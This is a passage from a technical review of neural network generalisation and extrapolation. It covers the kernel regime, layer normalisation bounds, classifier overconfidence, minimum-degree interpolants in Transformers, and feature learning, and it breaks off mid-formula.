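When training changes only the hidden weights, each example moves only the units that are above zero on it, and every unit is above zero on exactly one of xᵢ and −xᵢ. If xᵢ moves its units by λᵢxᵢ and −xᵢ moves the others by −λᵢ(−xᵢ), all units move by the same amount. Summed over the d pairs, every unit moves by the same vector c, apart from a common scale and the sign of its output weight. At a new input x, half the units are above zero and each contributes a multiple of c·x, so the network's output changes by a multiple of c·x. The λᵢ can be chosen to make this change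 equal to β·x. Because the movement is a combination of the training gradients, it is the minimum-norm solution that gradient descent finds.

If the training data are sampled randomly from a distribution whose support contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin, the prediction at every x converges in probability to β·x as the number of examples grows. Even a small cube is enough, because the condition concerns the directions of the inputs and not their distances from the origin. The condition is stricter than the one for linear regression, which needs only d linearly independent inputs.

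Experiments with finite networks gave the same result. Errors on linear targets were small when the training data covered all directions, and much larger when one input was constant in training or some inputs were always negative. Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations in real data. If every camel in a set of photographs is in a desert, some combinations of features are missing, so the data don't cover all directions and the network may extrapolate incorrectly.

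The proof of the exact result assumes a network without thresholds, and this assumption matters. Suppose the one-input network also has thresholds, which start as standard normal random numbers and train along with the hidden weights. Its kernel becomes (xx′ + 1)(180 − φ)/360, where φ is the angle in degrees between the vectors (x, 1) and (x′, 1). With the same two examples, the average prediction for x ≥ 1 is

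f(x) = 2x + ½ − (2/π) x arctan x,

with the arctangent in radians. This equals 2 at x = 1, as it should, but at x = 10 it is only 11.1, and the slope approaches 1 instead of 2. If the examples are at ±10 with labels ±20, the final slope is 1.86. The exact result is therefore a good approximation when the training inputs are large compared with the starting thresholds, which may be why it describes ordinary networks well.

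### Other activations and architectures

The straight lines come from the ReLU, and other activation functions give other shapes. Xu and colleagues tested three and found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function. Networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off on both sides, extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, but not other targets. Cosine networks were hard to train on high-dimensional inputs, so they tested these only on inputs with one or two dimensions. Two-layer networks with squaring as the activation extrapolated a quadratic target well, but four-layer networks did not.

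A result from Ziomek and colleagues explains the last finding. An activation is homogeneous of degree p if multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵖ. The ReLU has p = 1 and squaring has p = 2. With L hidden layers, the kernel grows along a ray like t raised to the power p^L, which is t for the ReLU at any depth and t⁸ for three hidden layers of squaring.

In *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022), Wu, Zhu and colleagues proved that fully connected ReLU networks of any depth extrapolate linearly in the kernel regime. The paper is mainly about polynomial networks, which pass the original input through N separate ReLU layers and multiply the results unit by unit. Multiplying the input by t multiplies each of the N factors by t, so the output is multiplied by tᴺ. Along a ray, the trained network's prediction is therefore a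 polynomial of degree at most N. Such a network can follow curves that an ordinary ReLU network cannot, but its error also grows faster if it has learned the wrong curve.

Wu and colleagues also state that a polynomial network of degree 2 learns any quadratic target exactly if the training data contain d perpendicular unit vectors and their opposites. This cannot be true in general. If those vectors lie along the coordinate axes and are the only examples, the target x₁x₂ is zero at all of them, so the training data are identical to those for a target that is zero everywhere.

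Designers can also build the nonlinear part of a task into the network and leave only a linear part to learn. Xu and colleagues propose that this is why graph neural networks, which pass information between the nodes of a graph, often work on graphs much larger than those in training. To find shortest paths, an algorithm repeatedly adds the length of an edge to a known distance and takes the minimum over neighbouring nodes. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to add. Xu and colleagues proved a simplified case in the kernel regime. In experiments on finding shortest paths, finding the largest number of connections at any node, and predicting the motion of bodies under gravity, networks with suitable built-in operations predicted well on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and edge weights. On familiar inputs, a ReLU network can approximate the minimum without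 the built-in operation, so ordinary test accuracy may not show whether the architecture includes it.

### Far from the data but near the origin

The theorem on linear growth concerns distance from the origin, not distance from the data. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) considers predictions near the origin when the training inputs all lie very far away in one direction. Kim finds that, in the kernel regime, a two-layer ReLU network with thresholds predicts a quadratic function there.

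The simplest case is a single training example at a large distance T with label y, in one dimension. If training changes both layers, the average prediction at a point u near the origin is approximately

(y/T) × [1/(2π) + u/2 + (u/π) arctan u].

For small u, the bracket is close to 0.16 + 0.5u + 0.32u², so the prediction is approximately quadratic. Kim concludes that all higher-order terms vanish, but here the next term is −u⁴/(3π). The full curve is almost flat for large negative u and has a slope close to y/T for large positive u. It bends near the origin because a unit with weight a and threshold b switches at b/a, and half of these switching points lie between −1 and 1 when the weights and thresholds are initialised from a standard normal distribution.

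### Layer normalisation

Linear growth can be dangerous if a network controls something physical. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images. If a pixel is brighter than any in training, an unbounded network could output an extreme voltage.

For any infinitely wide, fully connected network without normalisation whose activation is homogeneous of degree above ½, some finite training set makes the average prediction unbounded. The single example at x = 1 with label 2 is such a training set for the ReLU. The proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly the same direction, so the kernel values between them are positive and their growing contributions cannot all cancel.

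A layer normalisation, or layer norm, prevents this growth. It takes the values that one layer produces for a given input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the input becomes ten times as large, the values and their standard deviation both become about ten times as large, and the normalised values hardly change. When the layer norm comes directly after the first layer of weights, the kernel depends on the two inputs only through

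S(x, x′) = (x·x′/d + s²) / √[(‖x‖²/d + s²)(‖x′‖²/d + s²)],

where s is the scale of the starting thresholds. In one dimension with s = 1, the value of S between x′ = 1 and x is 1 at x = 1, 0.77 at x = 10 and 0.71 at x = 100, close to its limit of 0.707. The prediction therefore levels off along every ray, at a height that can differ from one ray to another.

Wherever the layer norm is placed, Ziomek and colleagues prove that K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. A bound on the predictions follows from the minimum-norm form of the kernel predictor. The average prediction is g(x)·w, where g(x) is the gradient and w the total movement of the parameters, so its size is at most ‖g(x)‖ ‖w‖. The first factor is √K(x, x), which is at most √C. For the second,

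‖w‖² = YᵀK(X, X)⁻¹Y ≤ ‖Y‖²/λ ≤ n (max|y|)²/λ,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K(X, X), assumed positive, and max|y| is the largest label in absolute value. Together these give

|average prediction| ≤ max|y| × √(Cn/λ)

at every input, however far away. The published formula is n√(C max|y|/λ), which does not scale correctly with the labels. With one training example, a label of 100 and the layer norm directly after the first layer, C equals λ and the published formula gives 10, although the trained network outputs 100 at the example itself. The correction does not affect the main conclusion that the predictions are bounded. Ziomek and colleagues extend that conclusion to most popular activation functions, and to other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by a layer norm.

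The bound can be very loose. With 1,000 examples and λ equal to C/100, it allows predictions about 316 times the largest label.

#### Tests on finite networks

Ziomek and colleagues first trained small ReLU networks, with two layers of 128 units, on one-dimensional sine, linear and quadratic data. Networks without layer norm continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the predictions of networks with layer norm soon levelled off. The position of the layer norm made little difference.

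They then trained similar networks on part of a dataset of 45,730 proteins, using nine physical and chemical features to predict a measure of structural difference. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On larger proteins, the networks with layer norm reached an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the network without it. On held-out smaller proteins, the two kinds differed in R² by at most 0.02. The network without layer norm made more extreme predictions on the larger proteins, and its errors grew faster with surface area.

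Boundedness alone does not explain the improvement. The comparison also included XGBoost, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its predictions are bounded because each tree can output only finitely many values, yet its R² on the larger proteins was only 0.27. The networks with layer norm must have levelled off at better values, which the theorem does not guarantee.

In a further experiment, networks estimated people's ages from photographs. They were trained on faces with four ethnicity labels and tested on faces in the remaining category, "Others". All the networks did about equally well on the groups they had trained on. On the new group, the network with a layer norm before the first of its two trained hidden layers had an R² of 0.47, the one with a layer norm before each hidden layer had 0.42, and the one without any did worst. This is weaker evidence for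 the theory, because faces from another group are not obviously larger inputs.

A bounded prediction can also be badly wrong. If the true rule is 2x, a network that levels off at 10 has an error of 1,990 at x = 1,000, while a ReLU network that has learned the correct slope has no error. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that layer norm solves extrapolation. Whether it is better for predictions to level off or grow linearly depends on the task and on whether a large error does more harm than a moderate one.

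#### Why the guarantee depends on training

Ziomek and colleagues prove that, for some architectures with layer norm, networks that minimise the training loss can still make arbitrarily large predictions. They start with an architecture without layer norm that has this property, then add layer norm in a way that lets the new architecture represent every function the old one could.

If an overparametrised network's last layer takes a weighted sum of more normalised features than there are training examples, some changes to the output weights have no effect on any training output. Multiplying such a change by a million still leaves the training loss the same, but can alter the prediction at another input enormously. Gradient descent in the kernel regime does not make such changes, for the same reason as in the linear model, so the guarantee depends on the implicit bias of training as well as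 on the architecture.

### Growing confidence

Linear growth makes classifiers overconfident. A classifier usually computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, exp(fₖ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). With two classes, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the scores. If the gap along some ray is half the distance from the origin, the classifier's confidence is 99.3% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at a distance of 20, even if the input resembles neither class.

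*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that in nearly every ReLU classifier, for almost every input, the confidence in some class approaches 100% as the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The theorem assumes that the network is piecewise linear and that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in any linear region. It covers finite networks however they were trained. High confidence is therefore not evidence that an input resembles the training data.

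One proposed remedy is to train the classifier to give low confidence on noise images and on nearby images chosen to maximise its confidence. In experiments, this greatly reduced confidence away from the data with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The problem remains at large enough distances, where the theorem still applies because the network is still piecewise linear. Changing the architecture can remove the problem entirely. If the scores depend on radial basis functions, which fall towards zero with distance from a set of centres, all the scores become equal far away and the classifier assigns every class the same probability.

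Layer norm is a partial remedy. For any fixed parameters, a network that passes all its information through a layer norm has bounded scores, because the normalised values have a limited overall size. If every score lies between −B and B and there are k classes, the confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + (k − 1)exp(−2B)). But with ten classes and B = 5, that limit is 99.96%, so a classifier with layer norm can still be almost certain about an input far from its training data.

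## Held-out regions and the lowest-degree function

Training data can also leave out inputs that are no larger than the rest, such as one pattern of +1s and −1s. Abbe and colleagues call performance on the missing inputs generalisation on the unseen. They split the possible inputs into a seen part and an unseen part, assume that the network matches the target function on every seen input, and measure its average error over the unseen part. Because the network has complete data on the seen part and none on the unseen part, only its implicit bias determines what it learns on the unseen part. For several kinds of model, that bias leads to the minimum-degree interpolant or a function close to it.

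### Degree and degree profile

Any function of variables that equal +1 or −1 is a sum of products of distinct variables, each with a coefficient. Squares never appear, because x² = 1. For example, if +1 means yes and −1 means no, the majority vote of three voters is

Maj(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The degree of a function is the number of variables in its longest product, which is 3 for the majority function. The degree profile lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. For the majority function it is (¼, 0, ¾, 0), for degrees 3, 2, 1 and 0. The smaller of two profiles is the one with the smaller value at the first entry where they differ. The minimum-degree interpolant is the interpolant with the smallest profile.

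Only one interpolant has the smallest profile. If two did, their average would also fit the training data. Its profile would be smaller, because averaging two different sets of coefficients with equal sums of squares reduces the sum of squares.

### Three voters

In the three-voter example described earlier, voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training. Every interpolant that uses only the three votes therefore has the form

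Maj(x) + (a + bx₃)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

for some numbers a and b. The coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ is b − ½, so b = ½ removes the only product of three variables. Among the products of two variables, a affects only x₁x₂, whose coefficient is a, so the smallest profile has a = 0. The minimum-degree interpolant is therefore

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | In training? | Majority | Minimum-degree interpolant |
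|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | no | −1 | −3 |

When voters 1 and 2 both vote no and voter 3 votes yes, the majority is no, but the interpolant outputs +1. When all three vote no, its output has the right sign but the wrong magnitude. The interpolant is simpler than the majority function only in that it avoids the product of three variables. It is less symmetric, since it treats voter 3 differently from the others, and its squared coefficients add up to 2 instead of 1.

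### Which models provably have this bias

The main theorem of Abbe and colleagues concerns random features models, which are two-layer networks with untrained hidden weights. With d inputs, each hidden weight is typically of size 1/√d, so a hidden unit depends only weakly on any one input and even more weakly on products of several. The squared coefficient of a product of k inputs in a hidden unit's output is on average of order 1/dᵏ. For that product to have coefficient c in the network's output, the output weights need a squared length of order c²dᵏ.

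Gradient descent from zero output weights finds the minimum-norm interpolant, so it avoids high-degree products. With d = 40 and constant factors left out, the squared norm is ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 40³ = 16,030 for the majority function and 1.5 × 40 + ½ × 40² = 860 for the minimum-degree interpolant. Choosing a and b to minimise the norm gives x₁x₂x₃ a coefficient of −1/(d + 1), which approaches zero as d grows. At d = 40 it is −0.024, compared with −0.5 in the majority function.

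The theorem assumes that the target depends on a fixed number of variables, P, and that the values of those variables define the missing region. The number of hidden units must go to infinity first, and then d. The activation function must express products of every degree up to P strongly enough. ReLU fails this condition because it expresses products of three, five or any larger odd number of variables too weakly. Abbe and colleagues illustrated this with the target x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆, with x₁ = 1 throughout training. A model with the activation (1 + z)⁶ learned x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆, the minimum-degree interpolant. The ReLU model also replaced x₁x₂x₃ with x₂x₃, but gave equal coefficients to x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆.

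Two more theorems cover networks without activation functions, which can compute only linear functions. The target is linear, and one input, xₖ, equals 1 in every training example, so the data determine only the sum of the constant term and the coefficient of xₖ. The minimum-degree interpolant puts the whole sum into the constant. Ordinary linear regression that starts from zero instead splits it equally between the two, as in the earlier two-weight example.

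Extra layers change the result. In a diagonal linear network, the coefficient of each input is a product of two or more weights, while the constant is a single parameter. If everything starts near zero, the constant has a large gradient, but each weight's gradient is small because it is multiplied by the other weights. The constant therefore accounts for nearly the whole sum before the coefficient of xₖ can grow. Abbe and colleagues proved that, with infinitesimally small training steps, starting from small enough random values makes the final coefficient as small as one likes. They proved a similar result for two-layer fully connected linear networks if the output weights start larger overall than the first layer's parameters, and conjectured that it holds for deeper ones.

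### Transformers

Most current language models are Transformers, networks whose attention layers let each position in the input draw information from other positions. No theorem establishes the minimum-degree bias for them, but it often appears in experiments. Abbe and colleagues trained 12-layer Transformers on every seen input of several tasks with 15 variables, using ten random starts per task. In one task the target was x₁x₂, and the two variables were never both −1 in training. The Transformers learned a function very close to the minimum-degree interpolant, x₁ + x₂ − 1, which equals −3 when both variables are −1, where the target is +1. They also learned nearly the minimum-degree interpolant for the three-voter majority with 37 irrelevant variables added.

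Another target was a symmetric function that arranges 15 variables in a circle and sums the product of each three consecutive variables. Training left out the inputs with x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1, an eighth of the total. The minimum-degree interpolant is wrong by 8 on each of these, so its mean squared error over all inputs is 64/8 = 8. The Transformers had an error of 8.14, so they did not exploit the symmetry. When Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for changing the output when the inputs are shuffled, the error fell to 0.95.

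*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tasks with five runs each. For x₁x₂, every run got the missing pattern wrong. For the majority function, accuracy on the unseen inputs averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The minimum-degree interpolant has the right sign on half of those inputs. Four runs at 50% accuracy and one at 100% would give almost exactly this mean and standard deviation.

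They then added a learnable mask to the attention layers and initialised it with a hand-made pattern of the positions that should interact. Accuracy on the unseen inputs rose to 100% in both tasks. Random masks did not consistently improve accuracy. Initialising the attention layers' ordinary weights to produce the same pattern did not help with x₁x₂, because training erased the pattern. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the structure of the task in advance. It therefore shows that designers can change the bias, but it does not help them choose a bias when the rule is unknown.

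### Leaks and exceptions

In the task with target x₁x₂, every interpolant that uses only those two variables can be written as

αx₁x₂ + (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage. At the missing pattern this function equals 4α − 3, so its sign is correct only if α is above ¾. They found larger leakage in ReLU networks with four hidden layers, and in mean-field networks, than in Transformers. A mean-field network has two layers and averages its hidden units' outputs, and its hidden weights change substantially in training even when it is very wide. Larger learning rates increased the leakage of the four-layer ReLU networks, but it stayed below 0.5 up to the learning rate at which training became unstable.

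The type of attention also matters. The Transformers above let every position draw on every other, but many language models use causal attention, in which a position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. With causal attention and no explicit position information, the result depended on where the relevant variables were. When the target was the product of the first two variables, the leakage was 0.55 if the first variable was fixed at +1 in training and about zero if the second was fixed instead. Adding position information reduced the largest leakage across the eight arrangements tested to 0.17.

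The rule can fail completely when the target depends on every input bit. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a Transformer trained to output 1 if all 20 input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The last five bits were always 1 in training. In the test inputs, zeros appeared only in those five bits, and the Transformer answered correctly every time. The minimum-degree interpolant ignores bits that never vary in training, so it would have answered 1 every time. The paper proposes that a Transformer can search the whole input for a zero more easily than it can search only part of it. It measures a function's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a Transformer.

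Abbe and colleagues regard such results as boundary cases. They trained Transformers on a product of four variables, one of which was fixed at +1. With no other inputs, the networks almost recovered the full product, but its coefficient fell rapidly with a few irrelevant inputs. The minimum-degree rule is therefore a better guide when only a few of many inputs matter.

### Inputs longer than those in training

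The same bias can explain some failures on longer inputs. Take the parity function x₁x₂…xₖ, which is +1 if an even number of the variables are −1. A variable that equals +1 leaves the product unchanged, so the number of −1s can stand for the length of the input. If the training inputs contain at most r of them, Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one interpolant has degree r or less. For parity, its value at an input where s of the k variables are −1 is

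1 − 2s + 4C(s, 2) − … + (−2)ʳC(s, r),

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from s. When s is at most r, the sum equals (1 − 2)ˢ, which is the correct parity. When s is larger, the sum stops too early. With r = 2, the interpolant gives 7 for three −1s, where the parity is −1, and 17 for four, where it is +1.

A model with a minimum-degree bias learns this function instead of parity. Its mean squared error over all inputs is greater than C(k − 1, r)², which is about 9 million for k = 15 and r = 6. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Abbe and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the parity of 15 variables and found that training on shorter inputs led to a smaller coefficient on the full product and larger ones on low-degree terms. This agrees with the direction of the theory but does not confirm errors this large.

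The bias can also help training. Abbe and colleagues proposed starting with inputs that contain few −1s and gradually adding the rest, so that the network builds up from low-degree functions. A ReLU network learned the parity of 30 variables with this ordering, but failed without it even with 100,000 examples.

This theorem keeps the number of variables fixed, but a language model has to handle sequences longer than those in its training data. Degree is a less reliable guide to how well it will do on them. The majority of n symbols has degree n when n is odd, just as parity does, yet Transformers generalise to longer inputs much better on majority than on parity. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* attributes the difference to program length. In its experiments, Transformers identified the most frequent symbol in sequences well beyond the training length, but were no better than chance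 on parity for sequences five or more symbols longer than any in training. When they wrote out the running parity step by step, with labels marking the positions, every run trained on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50.

*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) offers another explanation. For one-layer Transformers, it calculates what fraction of a bounded region of parameter settings solves a task exactly on all inputs of length n. For reporting the first symbol, the fraction does not shrink as n grows. It shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n) for majority and 1/n³ for retrieving the symbol at a requested position. For parity, it is zero once n is large enough. At ten times the training length, accuracy was 100% on the first task, 83% on majority and 60% on retrieval. Changing how the network represents positions slowed the decline for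 retrieval to 1/n and raised accuracy to 85%. Accuracy was lower when the fraction shrank faster, with one exception, a version of the majority network in which the fraction shrank faster but accuracy did not fall.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) also studies parameter settings, and proves that randomly initialised Transformers are biased towards functions whose output seldom changes when one input changes. Parity is the opposite extreme, because changing any one input reverses its output. The theory also predicts that Transformers cannot learn to report the first symbol, but they do learn this at practical lengths. Even a suitable bias may not be enough for generalisation to longer inputs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) points out that a learner that always finds the least complex interpolant might still need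 impractically long training inputs to achieve it.

### Inputs with more than two values

The minimum-degree rule becomes less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, consider the target x₁x₂ when at least one of the two variables is always 1 in training, so the product always equals the other variable. The minimum-degree interpolant is again x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives 6 at (3, 4) instead of 12. Random features models with real-valued inputs and four common activations learned something close to this function.

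A simpler target breaks the rule. Suppose the target is the constant 1, x₁ is always 1 in training, and every other input takes at least three values. The minimum-degree interpolant is the constant 1. Pushkin and colleagues proved that a random features model with the activation (1 + z)² instead learns

(2/5)x₁ + 3/5

in the limit of many hidden units and then many inputs. At x₁ = −1 it predicts 0.2.

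The irrelevant inputs cause this. Raising the constant term of the network's output also tends to raise the coefficients of these inputs' squares. If the inputs are +1 or −1, their squares are constants and don't need to be cancelled. With three or more values the squares vary, so the model has to cancel them, which requires larger output weights. For large d, the function c₀ + c₁x₁ needs output weights with a squared length proportional to d(c₀²/6 + c₁²/4). The constant then adds nearly as much to the squared length as x₁ does, and among functions with c₀ + c₁ = 1, the squared length is smallest when c₀ = 3/5 and c₁ = 2/5. In a simulation with 15 inputs, Pushkin and colleagues measured 0.62 and 0.37. A sigmoid (S-shaped) activation gave almost exactly the constant 1, so the result also depends on the activation.

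Random features models always learn a function of the lowest possible degree, whatever values the inputs take, when the activation is a polynomial with no zero coefficients and the hidden weights shrink towards zero while the number of inputs stays fixed. Standard initialisation does not shrink the weights in this way.

Transformers can also depart from the rule. Pushkin and colleagues trained one on the target x₁x₂ with inputs of −1, 0 or 1, again with at least one of the two variables equal to 1. It learned approximately

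½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. On these inputs, the formula equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. It predicts −1 at (−1, −1), where the target is +1 and the minimum-degree interpolant gives −3. Taking a minimum may be easy for a Transformer, since RASP-L includes it as a basic operation and the 20-bit task above also amounts to finding the smallest input.

Pushkin and colleagues prove that a different encoding restores the rule for random features models. The encoding represents n possible values by n equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. With two values, the points are +1 and −1, and with four they are 1, i, −1 and −i. With this encoding and standard initialisation, the models again converge to a function of the lowest possible degree as the numbers of hidden units and inputs grow. Predictions can therefore depend on which numbers represent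 the categories.

Another option is to give each category its own variable, which is 1 when the category is present and 0 otherwise. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied models with a fixed kernel that depends only on how many components two inputs share. They proved that such a model's output for a new combination of two familiar components can only be the sum of a value for each component. The model therefore cannot generalise from examples in which A matches B and B matches C to A matching C.

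Even when the correct answer is a sum, the model may get its size wrong. In one example, each component stands for a whole number from −4 to 4, the target is the sum of the two numbers, and training includes only pairs with at least one zero. If the model's representation gives a weight of 0.4 to each component and 0.2 to the specific pair, it predicts only two-thirds of the correct sum for new pairs, because part of what it learns from each training pair applies only to that pair. If training instead includes every pair that contains a number from −2 to 2, the prediction rises to 91% of the correct sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar underestimates in convolutional networks, residual networks and Transformers trained to add the values of two images, and larger training sets reduced them, as the theory predicts.

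## What changes when networks learn their own features

The kernel formula assumes that training hardly changes a network's internal representations, meaning the values its hidden units take on a given input. When training does change them, it also changes which inputs the network treats as similar, and therefore how the training data affect predictions on other inputs.

### Two regimes and what controls them

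In the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime, training barely changes the hidden units' values on any given input. In the feature-learning or rich regime, training changes them substantially, and the NTK changes with them. Networks can also fall anywhere in between.

The simplest way to control how much a network learns its own features is to multiply its output by a number α. Suppose the output is αh(x), with h near zero at the start. To raise the output by 1, training only has to raise h by 1/α. If α is large, the parameters barely move, so the gradients that define the NTK barely change. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network of 200 ReLU units trained to imitate a network of three. With α = 0.1, the hidden weight vectors grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units. With α = 30,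 they hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

Many papers write the multiplier as 1/γ, so a small γ means lazy training. Dividing the output by γ divides the kernel by γ², so experimenters usually multiply the learning rate by γ² to keep the outputs changing at about the same speed.

The size of the starting weights has a similar effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without thresholds, halving every starting weight divides the output by four, so the weights must grow by a larger factor to fit the same labels. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) varied the variances of two sets of starting weights from 0.001 to 100 in a problem that nests one regression inside another. Test loss was lowest when both sets were small.

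The effect of width depends on these scales. In the two-layer network described earlier, which divides its output by √m, each of the m hidden units moves by about 1/√m. In a mean-field network, which divides by m instead, the movement does not shrink with width. With 10,000 units, the typical movement is about 0.01 in the first case and about 1 in the second. The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, extends this to deep networks by scaling the output, the starting weights and the learning rate so that representations change by a similar amount at every width. The kernel regime is therefore only one of the possible infinite-width limits, and in others the network can learn features.

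### How far practical networks are from the kernel regime

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) report that realistic networks usually operate outside the kernel regime. These networks have finite widths, and developers train them for a long time with fairly large learning rates. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) found that longer training and larger learning rates both made the NTK change more.

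In the earlier CIFAR10 comparison, ordinary networks were much more accurate than their kernel predictors. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how this gap depends on the amount of data. One task used staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each product adds a variable to an earlier one. The network and its NTK predictor had similar test errors up to about 1,000 examples, after which the network's error was orders of magnitude lower. A network that has learned to respond to x₁ can use that to find x₁x₂, but a fixed kernel cannot adapt in this way. On CIFAR10, a wide residual network and its NTK predictor improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 examples.

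Some training of language models may still be in the lazy regime, where a network is close to linear in its parameters. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that this is true of fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller dataset. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) hypothesises that it is also true of a form of reinforcement learning used on language models. A network can also change regime during training. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a proposal that such a change explains grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on test data only much later.

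### Adding up a changing kernel

The first step in deriving the kernel formula holds at every moment of training, even if the kernel changes. Let K_t be the kernel at time t and f_t the network's function at that time. With very small steps and the same squared loss as before, adding up all the changes gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, xᵢ)(f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ) dt.

Each training example still changes the prediction at x in proportion to its current error and its current similarity to x. If K_t is constant and training continues to an exact fit, the result is the kernel regression formula.

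Pedro Domingos published a version of this formula in 2020 and called the integral of K_t over training the path kernel. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) extended it to steps of finite size, with an error of the order of the sum of squared step sizes. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended it to SGD and to Adam, a widely used variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter. This version gives the average output over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. These results assume smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

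Domingos concluded that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, a model that predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Courtois and colleagues point out that in his version the weights depend on the test input, so only the rate of change of the network's output at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. The formula also cannot be used to predict what a network will learn, because K_t depends on the path the parameters take, and finding that path requires training the network.

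Courtois and colleagues also argue that there is no reason to expect trained networks to extrapolate well, because they resemble kernel machines. The formula alone does not support this conclusion, since a linear model obeys it with K(x, x′) = x·x′ and can extrapolate a linear target perfectly. How well a network extrapolates depends on which similarities training produces.

Guo and colleagues examined these similarities in small experiments. In one, a network learned to separate points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disc. As training went on, the 100 training points most similar to each of several chosen points under the kernel came increasingly from the same class, while the 100 nearest in ordinary distance usually included both classes. Image classifiers showed the same trend, and after training the kernel was large between images of the same class and close to zero between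 images of different classes.

These similarities did not carry over well to new classes. After a network had trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, the gradients at images of 5 to 9 formed no distinct clusters in a two-dimensional projection. Another network, trained on all ten handwritten digits, recognised printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. It tended to be more accurate on digits whose printed and handwritten versions were more similar under the kernel. This pattern is suggestive, but the test used only ten printed images per digit.

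### A different norm

In the kernel regime, gradient descent finds the interpolant that requires the smallest parameter movement. For some networks that learn features, theorists have identified a different measure of size that gradient descent minimises.

In a two-layer ReLU network without thresholds, each hidden unit has a weight vector w and an output weight a. Doubling w and halving a changes neither the function nor the unit's strength, |a|‖w‖. For a given strength s, the smallest possible value of a² + ‖w‖² is 2s. Among networks that represent a given function, the smallest sum of squared weights is therefore twice the smallest sum of strengths. This smallest sum of strengths is the function's variation norm.

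Spreading a network's output over many similar units lowers the kernel norm but not the variation norm. In a network with fixed hidden weights, the penalty is the sum of the squared output weights. An output weight of 1 on one unit gives a penalty of 1, but output weights of 0.01 on 100 similar units give a total penalty of only 0.01. If all the hidden weight vectors have length 1, the sum of strengths is 1 in both cases. Any strength in directions that don't help to fit the data adds to the variation norm, so minimising that norm favours functions that depend on few directions.

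Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, use a theorem about this norm by Chizat and Bach (2020). The theorem covers classifiers trained with the logistic loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing and only the function's shape settles. It assumes that the network has two layers, is infinitely wide and has units that start in every direction, and that training converges to some shape. Under these assumptions, the limiting classifier has the largest possible margin relative to its variation norm. The margin is the smallest amount by which any training example is on the correct side. If only the output weights are trained, the classifier instead has the largest margin relative to its kernel norm.

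#### One relevant input out of 100

The two norms can lead to different predictions. For example, suppose a regression network has 100 inputs and two training examples. One has x₁ = 1, the other has x₁ = −1, all the other inputs are zero, and both labels are 1. The function |x₁| fits these data and depends on a single input.

Using the kernel given earlier, the average prediction in the kernel regime is

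f(x) = x₁(1 − φ/90),

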